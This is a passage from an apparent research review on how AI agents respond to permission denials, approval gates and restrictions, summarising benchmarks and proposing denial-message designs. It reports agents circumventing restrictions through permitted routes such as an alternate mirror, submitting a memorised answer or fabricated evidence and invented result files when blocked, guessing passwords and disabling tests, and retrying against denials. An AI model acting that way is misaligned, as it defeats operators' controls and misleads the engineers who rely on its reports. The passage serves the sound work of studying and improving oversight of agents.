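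In one of the team's examples, a user asked for a database migration with "make migrate", a command that also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

That worked because the database was a file inside the container. Most production changes take effect outside it, on a cloud provider's servers or a shared cluster, and restoring a snapshot of the agent's container doesn't undo them. With the network disabled, the deletion at PocketOS would have appeared in the report only as an attempted connection to Railway. To observe the effects of such a change safely, an operator needs a copy of the target system, as in PGAIBench. The copy has to resemble production closely enough, which is difficult when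 the live database holds terabytes of data and serves constant traffic.

### What simulated approvers can't reproduce

Scripts and models don't get tired, which is an advantage in live use. But it also means that experiments using them as approvers provide little evidence about a gate that sends the same requests to people.

Simulated approvers also answer within seconds, or at once in the case of a script. A person may take minutes or hours, while the system keeps changing. So none of these experiments tests whether an approved change still suits the system when the approval arrives, or how an agent behaves during a long wait. Caper blocks a command three seconds after the agent proposes it, before the agent has had time to do anything else.

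An engineer may know things that aren't written down, such as that the finance team runs its month-end report from a replica, or that a service took an hour to recover from its last restart. Users can put some of this into a configuration. Anthropic lets them describe which repositories, cloud storage and internal services the classifier should trust, and by default the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. But someone has to know that a fact is relevant before writing it down. The experiments with simulated approvers don't test this kind of knowledge, because the benchmark's designers supply everything that determines the right answer.

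Accountability is the hardest of these to simulate. A model never has to restore the data or explain a bad decision to colleagues. If it approves a change that causes an outage, the audit trail can record its reasons, but the organization still has to decide whether responsibility lies with the engineer who gave the agent its task, the administrator who turned on automatic approval, or the company that supplied the model.

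## Experiments on agents working under fixed restrictions

Many denials involve no approver. An operator removes a permission before the agent starts, and the system returns a short error whenever the agent tries an action that requires it. The agent at PocketOS would have received such an error if its token had lacked deletion rights. Nobody is there to explain or reverse the denial, so the agent has to either find a permitted way to finish the task or give up.

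### How Boundary-Bench works

The most detailed test of this situation comes from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works at a command line to build software, recover data or set up servers. It runs each task under three policies:

- Under the control policy, the agent has administrator ("root") rights, open internet access and permission to write anywhere.
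- Under the non-root policy, it runs as an ordinary user, with no other limits.
- Under the strict policy, it runs as an ordinary user, can write only to its working directory and a few others, and can reach only 205 approved internet domains, most of them for software development.

The operating system enforces a policy that the agent hasn't been told about. The agent finds out about a limit when a command fails with a bare error such as HTTP 403 ("forbidden"). The team tested 12 models, each paired with one harness, and ran every task three times under each policy, for 9,612 runs in total.

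A strict policy can make a task impossible, so the team first checked which tasks an agent could still solve. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own reference solution worked under the strict policy. For another 32, the team wrote a new solution that obeyed the policy, often by installing software in the working directory instead of system-wide. The other seven had no permitted solution, because six required the agent to write somewhere the policy had made read-only and one required a file from a site outside the approved list.

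The team also found that five of the automatic tests rejected valid solutions, because they looked for a tool only where an administrator would have installed it. On a task that involved building the database program SQLite, correcting the test raised the success rate under the strict policy from 0% to 80.6%. An operator who measures agents under tighter permissions could easily blame the agent for failures caused by an outdated test.

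### More timeouts and wrong solutions

On the 82 solvable tasks, success fell by 7.4 percentage points between the control and strict policies.

| Policy | Runs that succeeded | Runs that timed out | Runs with a wrong solution | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

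About three-quarters of the drop in success appeared as soon as agents lost administrator rights. Success fell mainly on the 32 tasks that needed a new reference solution, from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. An operations team could similarly predict which tasks restrictions will affect by replaying its runbooks with the agent's permissions before giving the agent any work.

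Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents under restriction keep working instead of giving up. The rise in timeouts supports this, but the early-stop figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a failed run counts as an early stop only if it is among the shortest tenth of runs for that task. An agent that works for a while, finds that the policy blocks every approach it can think of, and reports this would usually be counted under "wrong solution". The categories therefore can't show how often agents stopped for good reasons.

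Success rates fell and running costs rose by very different amounts across the models. These figures use the original tests, so they slightly overstate the drop in success.

| Model | Success lost, all 89 tasks | Added cost, all 89 tasks | Success lost, 82 solvable tasks | Added cost, 82 solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 points | 167% | 2.4 points | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 points | 29% | 3.2 points | 24% |
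| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 points | 16% | 12.2 points | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 points | 21% | 13.5 points | 20% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of the 12 models, but its cost rose the most. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the solvable tasks fell only slightly more, and its cost rose much less, so high spending isn't the only way to cope with restrictions. The harness matters too, since the drop in Grok 4.5's success rate across all 89 tasks grew from 7.1 to 13.9 points when it ran in Codex instead of its usual harness. With only three runs per task, small differences between models mean little.

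### What a count of denials can show

Under the strict policy, about a third of the runs with complete logs (675 of 2,051) included at least one denial. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, and runs that hit a privilege limit averaged 1.4 privilege denials. Runs that tried to write to a read-only location had exactly one denial of that kind.

The count of network denials can't establish that agents kept resubmitting the same request, because package installers often retry a blocked site automatically, and one decision by the agent can therefore produce several denials. The team estimates that 62% of network denials were for a destination the policy had already blocked in the same run, but it couldn't separate the agent's own retries from automatic ones. A second request to the same site may also be for a different file rather than a repeat of the first request.

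Denials also accumulate when an agent changes its approach. One task required a statistics package for the programming language R. In 31 of 36 runs, the main R package repository returned a 403. The agents then tried one mirror after another, adding a denial for each blocked mirror, until they found the package in an approved repository.

The team found no repeated attempts after a read-only or privilege error. Agents may treat these errors as final and a 403 as temporary. Or the difference may come from the installers rather than the agents, because automatic retries are common in network software and rare in file operations.

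The counts probably understate persistence as well, because they exclude runs with long transcripts, which the team's storage cut off. Only 213 of Grok 4.5's 801 runs had complete logs, so the counts leave out most runs from the model with the largest rise in cost.

In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), human annotators examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, without added restrictions. They recorded what agents did after the point from which a run never recovered. In 15% of the runs, the agent mostly repeated the same approach. In 24%, it kept trying new repairs for a problem it had misdiagnosed, and these runs accounted for more of the wasted steps (39%, compared with 29%). A harness that blocks identical retries wouldn't prevent these misdirected repairs. The agent stopped promptly in only 18% of the runs, although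 the annotators knew how each run ended and the agents didn't.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how a terse error can mislead an agent. The agent tried to create a shared directory using sudo, the command for acting as administrator, and received "sudo: not found". The program wasn't installed, but the agent took the error for a denial of permission and eventually built the directory in the wrong place.

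### When a new route is good behavior

Davidovich and colleagues examined two tasks more closely, running GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each under both the control and strict policies. One task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler. The strict policy blocked the usual way of installing the necessary tools, so the agent typically built them from source. This roughly tripled the median cost, but the success rate stayed at about 84%. The other task was to train an image classifier with an old software library. The median cost also tripled, and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

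The team read all 200 transcripts from the strict policy and attributed 97% of the added cost to building permitted alternatives, such as rebuilt tools or substitute data. That effort was worthwhile on CompCert, but it usually failed on the classifier, where failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. These two tasks aren't typical, since Luna's average cost across the benchmark rose by only 16%.

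An agent can defeat the purpose of a restriction while using only permitted routes. One of Boundary-Bench's reference solutions does this in a task that requires a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that isn't on the approved list. The solution downloads identical files from Hugging Face's older storage on Amazon's cloud, which the list allows. This is resourceful if the operator left Hugging Face off the list by oversight, but if the operator did so because nobody had vetted the models there, the download brings in what the restriction was meant to keep out. Boundary-Bench treats whatever the operating system permits as compliant, and a bare 403 error includes no reason for the refusal. An agent that finds another route to a refused resource would do better to ask before using it.

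Agents waste money when they keep working on a task that has no permitted solution, and the published costs allow a rough estimate of how much. Running all 89 tasks once with Grok 4.5 cost $46.20 under the control policy and $123.49 under the strict one. The seven impossible tasks accounted for $1.28 of the first figure and $47.85 of the second, so about 60% of the added cost went to work that could not succeed. A few very long runs could explain much of this. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the cost of the same seven tasks rose only from $1.86 to $2.18, but it is unclear from the totals whether Terra identified the tasks as impossible or just submitted wrong solutions sooner.

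Agents often continue with impossible tasks even when they have a chance to decline. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used. They told nine models to first judge whether each task was feasible and to answer STOP if it wasn't. On average across four datasets, GPT-5.5 continued on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping early.

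The rate of wrongly continuing fell to as low as 2.6% when one model planned the task and another carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes a missing tool before work begins. Planning would help less with a restriction that appears only when a command fails, as in Boundary-Bench. A planner that refused every task would score 0% on this measure, so an operator would also need to check how often it refuses feasible work.

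Giving an agent a larger action budget may only lead it to waste more actions. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that answered questions using a source that kept failing. When the stated limit rose from 8 actions to 16, the agents waited until the 16th action to answer and roughly doubled their calls to the source, without answering more questions correctly. They stopped because of the limit rather than the evidence. Davidovich and colleagues recommend setting budgets to suit the restrictions an agent works under. This is sensible for solvable tasks, but extending every budget will also lead agents to waste more actions on impossible ones.

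An agent can also hide that a restriction stopped it. One of Boundary-Bench's impossible tasks was to count the tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face. In 13 runs, the agent passed by submitting the expected answer, 79586. In the run that Davidovich and colleagues describe, the download had failed with a 403 and the agent had never counted anything. It may have memorized the number in training. Zhao and colleagues found that agents used fabricated evidence to claim success in 26% of failed runs. In operations, an agent without access to a monitoring system might invent a plausible figure for memory use, and an engineer could then close the incident while the service was still failing. It would be far more useful for the agent to report promptly and honestly that it is blocked, but Boundary-Bench scores such a report as a failure.

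### What the setting leaves out

All of Boundary-Bench's tasks run in disposable containers, so a bad workaround wastes time and money but can't take down a service. The results therefore don't measure how often agents would choose a damaging alternative in production. The strict policy also leaves few ways around it, and the team tested each restriction before every run. A production environment may contain forgotten credentials that would let an agent bypass a restriction, and success in a sealed container doesn't show that the agent would not use them.

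The agents also had no approver to ask, though asking would often be the best option for a production change. Their restrictions covered whole classes of actions, such as writing outside the working directory, whereas an approver usually refuses one particular change. The agents received only bare errors, which is close to the worst case for communication, and they may behave differently when a denial includes a reason.

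### Scoring recovery after an access error

Benchmarks of recovery from tool failures can reward the wrong response to a denial. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) injects nine kinds of failure into customer-service and other tool-using tasks. One is an "auth error", with code 401 or 403, which usually means that the caller hasn't proved its identity or lacks permission. The benchmark treats this error like a timeout. It occurs at random in 3% of calls, and a tool never has more than two random failures in a row, so an agent that keeps retrying will usually get through.

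The benchmark also sets up three longer-lasting situations: the original tool remains usable, the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, or no usable route remains. In the third, the right response is escalation. Chen and colleagues use all three in training, with this reward:

- If the agent completes the task, R = e × r.
- Otherwise, R = 0.3 × (required actions completed ÷ all required actions) × r.

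The efficiency factor e starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth, to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor r is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four.

Suppose a lookup tool returns a lasting block. An agent that switches to an equivalent tool and finishes within 12 turns scores 1. An agent that completes two of four required actions and then hands the task to a person scores 0.15, even if the task was impossible and escalation was correct. The formula strongly discourages identical retries, but it favors any change of approach that completes the task, and it gives no credit for correct escalation. The published success rates exclude the impossible tasks because the underlying benchmarks cannot reward stopping. Chen and colleagues chose not to add a bonus for stopping because it might teach agents to give up too soon.

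Switching tools is harmless in the retail tasks, where the alternatives mostly look up the same information differently. For example, if the tool for fetching one order is down, the agent can fetch all of the customer's orders instead. But if an approver had refused access to that order, the same switch would retrieve the refused data, and the formula would still give the agent a full score.

The team also wrote recovery instructions that tell the agent to retry at least once after any failure, and to hand over to a person only after exhausting retries and alternatives. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the success rate in runs with auth errors rose from 13.5% to 25.9% with the instructions and accompanying reliability data, and to 36.1% when the team also trained the model. This improvement is useful if the error is a fault. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would also push past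 a real denial, but the training doesn't teach it to treat a denial differently. Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could encourage excessive retrying against real services.

Even for a real denial, the right response depends on the system. *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, treats denials as a normal part of operation and lets the operator choose how they are handled. In its "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In its "YOLO" mode, a language model grants permissions automatically and the agent retries until the action goes through, so identical retries are intended. According to the design's security analysis, however, an attacker could manipulate the model that grants permissions. A benchmark for operations agents would have to specify whether each 403 is a fault or a denial, tell the agent which it is, and give credit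 for escalation when no permitted route remains.

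## Experiments that vary what a denial says and allows

An operator chooses what an agent reads after a denial, whether it can ask a person for help, and how many more times it may try. The agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested got bare errors and had nobody to ask, which is about as little as an operator can offer. Several other experiments from 2026 measured the effect of offering more. They used customer-service, coding and banking tasks, so their numbers are only a rough guide to production infrastructure.

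### Naming the missing requirement

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether agents do better when a denial names the rule they broke. Their system, LeanGuard, checks every tool call before it runs against rules written in Lean, a programming language also used to check mathematical proofs. The team proved that the checker's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules, though this can't show that the rules are right.

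A rule can be a permit, which puts an action in an authorized class, a requirement, which adds a condition, or a forbid, which rules the action out. The checker combines them like this:

allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no rule produces an error).

Because of the last condition, missing data leads to a denial. The checker uses the live database and its own record of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy a rule just by writing that the customer has agreed.

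The experiment used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes orders, flights and phone plans for a simulated customer. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once per condition. A bare denial contained only the information that the call had not run. A denial with feedback also included the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

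| All five models | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran, once the agent had met the requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by an identical retry and another denial | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback reduced repetition most for the model with 2 billion parameters. With bare denials, its 271 blocked calls covered 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. With feedback, its 144 blocked calls covered 104 distinct actions, or about 1.4 attempts per action. The smallest model repeated itself equally often in both conditions.

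The gain in completed tasks is much less certain. If feedback had no effect, a gap of two points or more would still appear about one time in eight (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with feedback, completing 71.2% of tasks instead of 75.9%, but feedback probably wasn't the cause, because in 35 of the 43 tasks the model solved only in the bare-denial condition, the run with feedback never received a denial. Without any checker, the five models completed 72.7% of tasks.

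Sankar and colleagues also sorted the 1,613 rule denials by what would have fixed them.

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A different tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| Nothing, because the rules don't allow the action | 153 |

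In the last two rows, which make up 21% of the denials, the most useful message is an instruction to drop the request. A bare denial has the same text in all six cases, so the agent has to guess whether to fix something or give up.

For each of the 252 denials caused by argument values, a program also searched for a similar call that the rules would allow. It found one for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs would have sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. A gate for infrastructure could similarly work out a narrower firewall rule and offer it to the agent, but a designer would have to define which edits preserve what the user wanted.

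These tasks differ greatly from infrastructure work. A simulated customer confirms an exchange in one message, whereas a fresh database backup might take an hour and the colleague who has to agree to a change might be unavailable. LeanGuard also identifies exactly which rule failed, but an engineer who refuses a change because it looks wrong may not be able to say what would fix it.

### Reasons and instructions

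*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from giving reasons when an attacker had planted instructions in the text the agent read. The study ran MiniMax-M2.7 on 70 cases that were likely to produce denials, testing each case with three kinds of message.

| Message after a denial | Agent still completed the user's task | Agent received at least one more denial |
|---|---|---|
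| The condition that failed | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| "Tool call denied" | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| No message | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The generic message was barely better than silence. Each share comes from only a few dozen cases. The last column doesn't measure identical retries, because the second denial could be for a different call. A detailed reason might help a hijacked agent by revealing what the gate checks. None of the attacks succeeded with the detailed message here, but 70 cases are too few to rule out that risk.

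A direct instruction may be better than an explanation at making an agent stop. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused when it had no evidence for an answer. When the refusal included an explicit instruction, two models declined to answer 92.5% of the unanswerable questions on average. They declined 83.7% with an explanation and 79.5% with a bare refusal, which was almost the same as when the tool returned an empty list. When the tool instead showed search results with a mild warning, they declined 29.2%.

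Wording had no such effect on a third model, Search-R1, which almost never declined to answer. It searched more after a refusal and then answered anyway. In 72% of the cases where that answer was wrong, its reasoning cited a finding the tool had never returned.

Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that attaching recovery advice to a denial makes many models pursue the refused result, and they recommended that the harness leave such advice out. LeanGuard's hints only explain how to meet the rule, and the same checker reviews the agent's next attempt.

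### Where the denial appears

Agents usually receive a denial as the output of the tool they called, in the same place as a normal result or a fault. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether the message's position matters when its text stays the same. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error. The right response was to retry the same call after a temporary fault, to correct the call after an error that named a bad argument, and to stop and tell the user after a lasting barrier such as a permission denial.

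For some models, where the error was reported made a large difference. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of lasting barriers when the error stayed in the tool's output with no added guidance. It stopped in only 2% of cases when Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call and added a note about it, with an instruction to tell the user, to the end of the user's earlier message. The model stopped every time when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it.

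Stronger wording didn't make up for putting the note in the wrong place. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the note in the earlier message failed in all 60 cases, even when it read "Do not call any tool again," while a new message after the failed call worked in 59 of 60. Without these two models, however, the average difference between the two positions disappeared. An operator would therefore need to test the particular model, and should be careful with any harness feature that deletes old tool output to save space.

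The harness writes the new message but formats it as a user turn. Someone who later reads the audit trail could mistake it for something a person said, so the log should record the harness as its author.

Woo and colleagues also tried the new-message form with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests. In one condition, the service refused access. Each of two Qwen models attempted six such tasks.

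| When the service refused access | Original error | Added note in a new message |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent reported the problem | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Runs in which it wrote a made-up result file | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Average requests to the service, by model | 7.7 and 3.8 | 1 and 1 |

The note added both guidance and a new position, so this test can't separate their effects, and 12 runs is a small sample. But avoiding five invented results in 12 attempts would justify one extra message.

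The software that added the notes had to infer each error's kind from its text. On one benchmark, it attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of explicit errors and the wrong guidance to 3.9%. Success was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the software had the correct kind for every fault than when it inferred the kinds. An approval gate issues the denial itself, so it can easily label the message as a denial and not a fault.

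The label matters most when a fault warrants a retry. Woo and colleagues warn that a harness should encourage retries only for calls that are safe to repeat, such as reads.

### Giving the agent a way to ask a person

A clear denial still leaves an agent with an unfinished task, and often only a person can remove the obstacle. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents get an escalation tool. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and interferes with the environment in one of twelve ways. Six are lasting barriers, such as source code the agent can't edit or a missing dependency it can't install. Two are temporary faults that clear if the agent retries.

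For each lasting barrier, the team defined what an agent must have seen to know that it needed help. For example, an agent facing a write-protected folder must have had an edit refused, and must have either checked who owned the folder or been refused when it tried to change the permissions. Agents reached this point after about 7.5 steps on average, out of the 80 they were allowed.

Eight models then worked on the tasks with and without the escalation tool. Calling the tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence and the help needed. Agents without it could still finish honestly by marking their work as unverified.

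| Runs with a lasting barrier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after the agent had enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued until the harness stopped them | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling tests. Every one that the team detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This supports giving agents a legitimate way to stop before they start looking for other ways to finish the task.

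The tool came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. It helped some models far more than others. With the tool, the share of Kimi K2.5 runs that continued until the harness stopped them fell by 73 percentage points, while Qwen3-Coder-30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness that flagged the accumulated evidence and offered a partly completed ticket. In a separate test, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% with the monitor. A script then removed the barrier after each accepted ticket, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

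The tool also produced some needless escalations. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task without any repair, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Terra's repair success under temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a difference of about 13 of 204 runs. Some of that drop could be chance, because each combination of task and fault was run only once. Ten needless escalations in roughly 1,600 runs is a low rate, but an agent that behaves like Terra would page engineers for faults that a retry would have cleared.

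A harness could reduce this by telling the agent what kind of failure it has hit. The agent would then retry a few times before escalating if the failure was a fault on a call that is safe to repeat, but escalate immediately if it was a denial it can't resolve. ImpasseBench doesn't test this, because its agents had to identify the kind of obstacle themselves.

The main experiment also had no one answering the tickets. A model graded 3,149 of them and judged 74.1% good enough to act on. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already changed or tested. That omission is serious for a half-finished production change, because the engineer taking over needs to know what state the system is in.

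### Limits on repeated denials

Some agents will keep proposing refused actions regardless of the denial message, so most harnesses also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code's auto mode uses an approach Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue", in which the harness returns each denial with its reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than try to get around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the run if no person is connected. In the August 2026 version, reaching either limit switches the session to manual approvals, according to Anthropic's announcement.

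The limit of 20 covers an agent whose denials are spread among permitted actions. It should rarely stop a well-behaved agent by mistake, because at the classifier's published false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 mistaken denials. The limit of three is easier to reach, since an agent that resubmits one wrongly blocked command twice will reach it if the classifier blocks the command each time.

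The main argument for letting an agent continue after a denial is that it often finds an acceptable alternative. OpenAI reports that in the company's internal use, Codex does so after more than half of denials. OpenAI still stops Codex after repeated denials to reduce the chance that it games the reviewer.

A mistaken denial can make the whole task fail. *TACT-Bench* (2026) examined a guard that blocked 322 authorized calls in 1,242 harmless conversations. The guard let 175 of these calls through after the agent completed a required step, such as getting explicit confirmation. It never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed.

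A limit on denials can also end an agent's attempt because the gate failed. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two model-based gates on simulated banking tasks. After a denial, the agent received a generic message and could make at most two more proposals. A third denial ended the attempt, which happened in 71 runs with one gate and 108 with the other. In 67 of the 71 runs and 57 of the 108, no model had judged any of the proposals because the material for review was too large for the gate. The gate automatically withheld approval and sent the agent the same generic message as for a real refusal.

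An agent that knew about the size limit might have shortened its request or asked for help. Instead, the agent used up its remaining proposals on a gate that couldn't read them. The gates had separate verdicts for forbidden actions and for actions that lacked evidence, but the agent got the same text for both. Agents completed 81 of 270 scheduled runs with one gate and 70 with the other, compared with 121 when only basic checks applied. Some of the denials may have prevented bad actions, so Khatchadourian doesn't treat the lower figures as proof that the gates were wrong. The design had no step in which a person could resolve a disputed request.

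These results suggest counting a gate's own failures separately from its denials. An operator could also treat identical retries more strictly than changed requests. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) proposes this for agents that manage wireless networks. The gate doesn't review a resubmission that makes no progress, and after two in a row it refers the request to a person. It does review resubmissions that make progress, up to a fixed limit of K retries, so it reviews any one request at most K + 1 times.

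The outcome at the revision limit matters as much as the number of revisions allowed. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, allows two revised proposals after a block and then ends the task as a failure. *Think Before You Act* (2026) also allows two revisions for a call that changes data, but then runs the next proposal without a check. That rule may be reasonable for a reviewer meant to improve an agent's work without delaying it, but on a production approval gate it would let an agent run a refused action by asking three times.

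### A denial message for a schema migration

Suppose an agent asks to drop an unused-looking column from a live database, and the engineer on call refuses. A message based on these findings might read:

> DENIED by the on-call database engineer. This is a decision, not a technical fault. The migration did not run.
>
> Request: migration 42, which drops the "discount_code" column from the "orders" table in the production database.
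>
> Reason: The finance team's month-end report still reads this column, and the latest backup is 19 hours old.
>
> Scope: This denial covers removing or emptying the column in production by any means. You may still read the production schema and change the staging database.
>
> Required for approval: (1) a merged change that stops the report from reading the column; (2) a backup less than one hour old, with a successful test restore; (3) a rehearsal on a copy of the database in which the migration blocks other queries for less than two seconds. The gate will check all three before it asks an engineer again.
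>
> Contact: the database team, through the escalation tool. State what you have finished, what you have tested and what remains.
>
> Do not resubmit the migration until all three conditions hold. If you have no other permitted work, stop and report that the migration is waiting for approval.

Nobody has tested this exact message. It includes a scope line because a plain "deny" leaves both people and agents unsure what it covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. The system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the boundary explicit. When it blocks an email that would leak data, it also tells the agent not to send email to external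 addresses. The message alone doesn't enforce the boundary, so the gate needs a rule with the same scope.

The gate should be able to verify the conditions itself. If the agent could satisfy them by stating that a backup exists, a careless or hijacked agent would learn from the message what to write. The message also shouldn't promise approval once the conditions are met, since the engineer may learn of another problem in the meantime.

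If a small change would make the request acceptable, the engineer could edit it instead of refusing. In Pochampally's experiments with messaging tasks, most models carried out exactly what the approver's edited version said, once they could see the message text.

An engineer in the middle of an outage won't write all this. The harness can fill in the first line, the request and the closing instructions, and the team can prepare standard conditions for each type of change. The engineer then has to write only the reason and the scope, which take two or three sentences.

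## Audits of whether approvals and refusals are carried out

A human's decision matters only if the software carries out approved work and blocks refused work. For example, if an engineer approves a restart to end an outage and goes back to bed, the outage will continue if the restart never happens.

It is easy to fulfill one duty by ignoring the other. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, demonstrated this with two trivial programs. A program that never acted carried out none of 100 refused actions, but also completed none of 100 approved tasks. A program that always acted completed all the approved tasks and carried out all the refused actions. Their November audit therefore measured both duties, using these definitions:

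- **Refusal safety:** after a denial, the refused effect never occurs, even if something later reverses it.
- **Bounded authorization completeness:** every approved action finishes within a set number of turns, provided that it is still possible and still authorized, and that any conditions attached to the approval still hold.

At any moment, the work an agent still owes is

pending work = actions approved in the latest decision − actions confirmed as done.

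The word "latest" matters because an approver can withdraw an approval or replace it with another. "Confirmed" means the target system shows the effect, so an agent's report of success doesn't count.

### Agents that left approved work unfinished

The audit first tested whether models correctly follow an approval or rejection. The team wrote 100 cases using the online-shop tools from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test LeanGuard. Three models went through each case twice from the same starting data, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The team then checked the shop's records. If an approved action was missing, they ran it on a copy of the shop to confirm that the agent could still have done it.

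| Model | Approved cases completed | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

No model carried out a refused action, but each was tested on 100 cases, so its true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The rejections also held in 72 further runs that pressured the agent, for example by stressing that an order was urgent.

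The agents did not finish carrying out seven of the 300 approvals. Most often, the agent asked for confirmation it already had. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol canceled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, it confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange after the conversation moved to another topic. One of the seven may not be a mistake, because the agent had found a price difference and paused to tell the customer before going ahead.

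An unnecessary question delays a shopper by a few seconds, but during an outage it could delay a repair much longer if the engineer has approved the repair and stopped watching.

Deng and colleagues then repeated the approved cases many times, with several versions of the prompt. Of 3,300 runs, 68 (2.1%) ended with approved work unfinished. The most promising fix was a ledger in the prompt listing what the customer had approved and what the agent had finished. With it, each of the three models completed all 150 of its runs. GPT-6.1 Sol had completed 142 of 150 on the same tasks with the original prompt, but the improvement came from only three tasks and could be due to chance (p = 0.25). When the prompt instead restated the exact approved action, GPT-6.1 Sol also completed all 150 runs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still left six unfinished.

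### Frameworks that lost approved work

Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies a ready-made harness. To test the frameworks separately from the models, the team kept the agent's proposals, the decisions and the business records the same and varied how the framework paused and resumed.

In tests of Google's Agent Development Kit, the agent proposed two cancellations in each of three tasks. When both approvals arrived in one reply, the framework carried out only one cancellation, in every task and with every model. It carried out both when the approvals arrived in separate replies. Until Google fixes this, developers could avoid the problem by sending approvals separately.

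CrewAI, another framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. In workflows with parallel branches or a routing step, it recorded the approval but never put the approved step back on its schedule. Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI's code so that it kept track of unfinished branches, and the repaired copy completed all 672 actions. The 672 runs reused 37 distinct actions along paths the team had chosen to test, so the 50% failure rate does not indicate how often CrewAI would fail in ordinary use.

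CrewAI also blocked the refused action in all 672 runs with a rejection. A company that tested only whether its gate stops refused changes would have given this version a perfect score.

Agno, a third framework, instead carried out work that no longer had approval. In one banking test, the approver allowed a transfer only if a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but Agno still made the transfer in all four approved runs with each model. In a second test, the approver withdrew one transfer and approved a different one. Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new instruction, again in all four runs with each model. The version checks and reservations described earlier are meant to prevent these failures.

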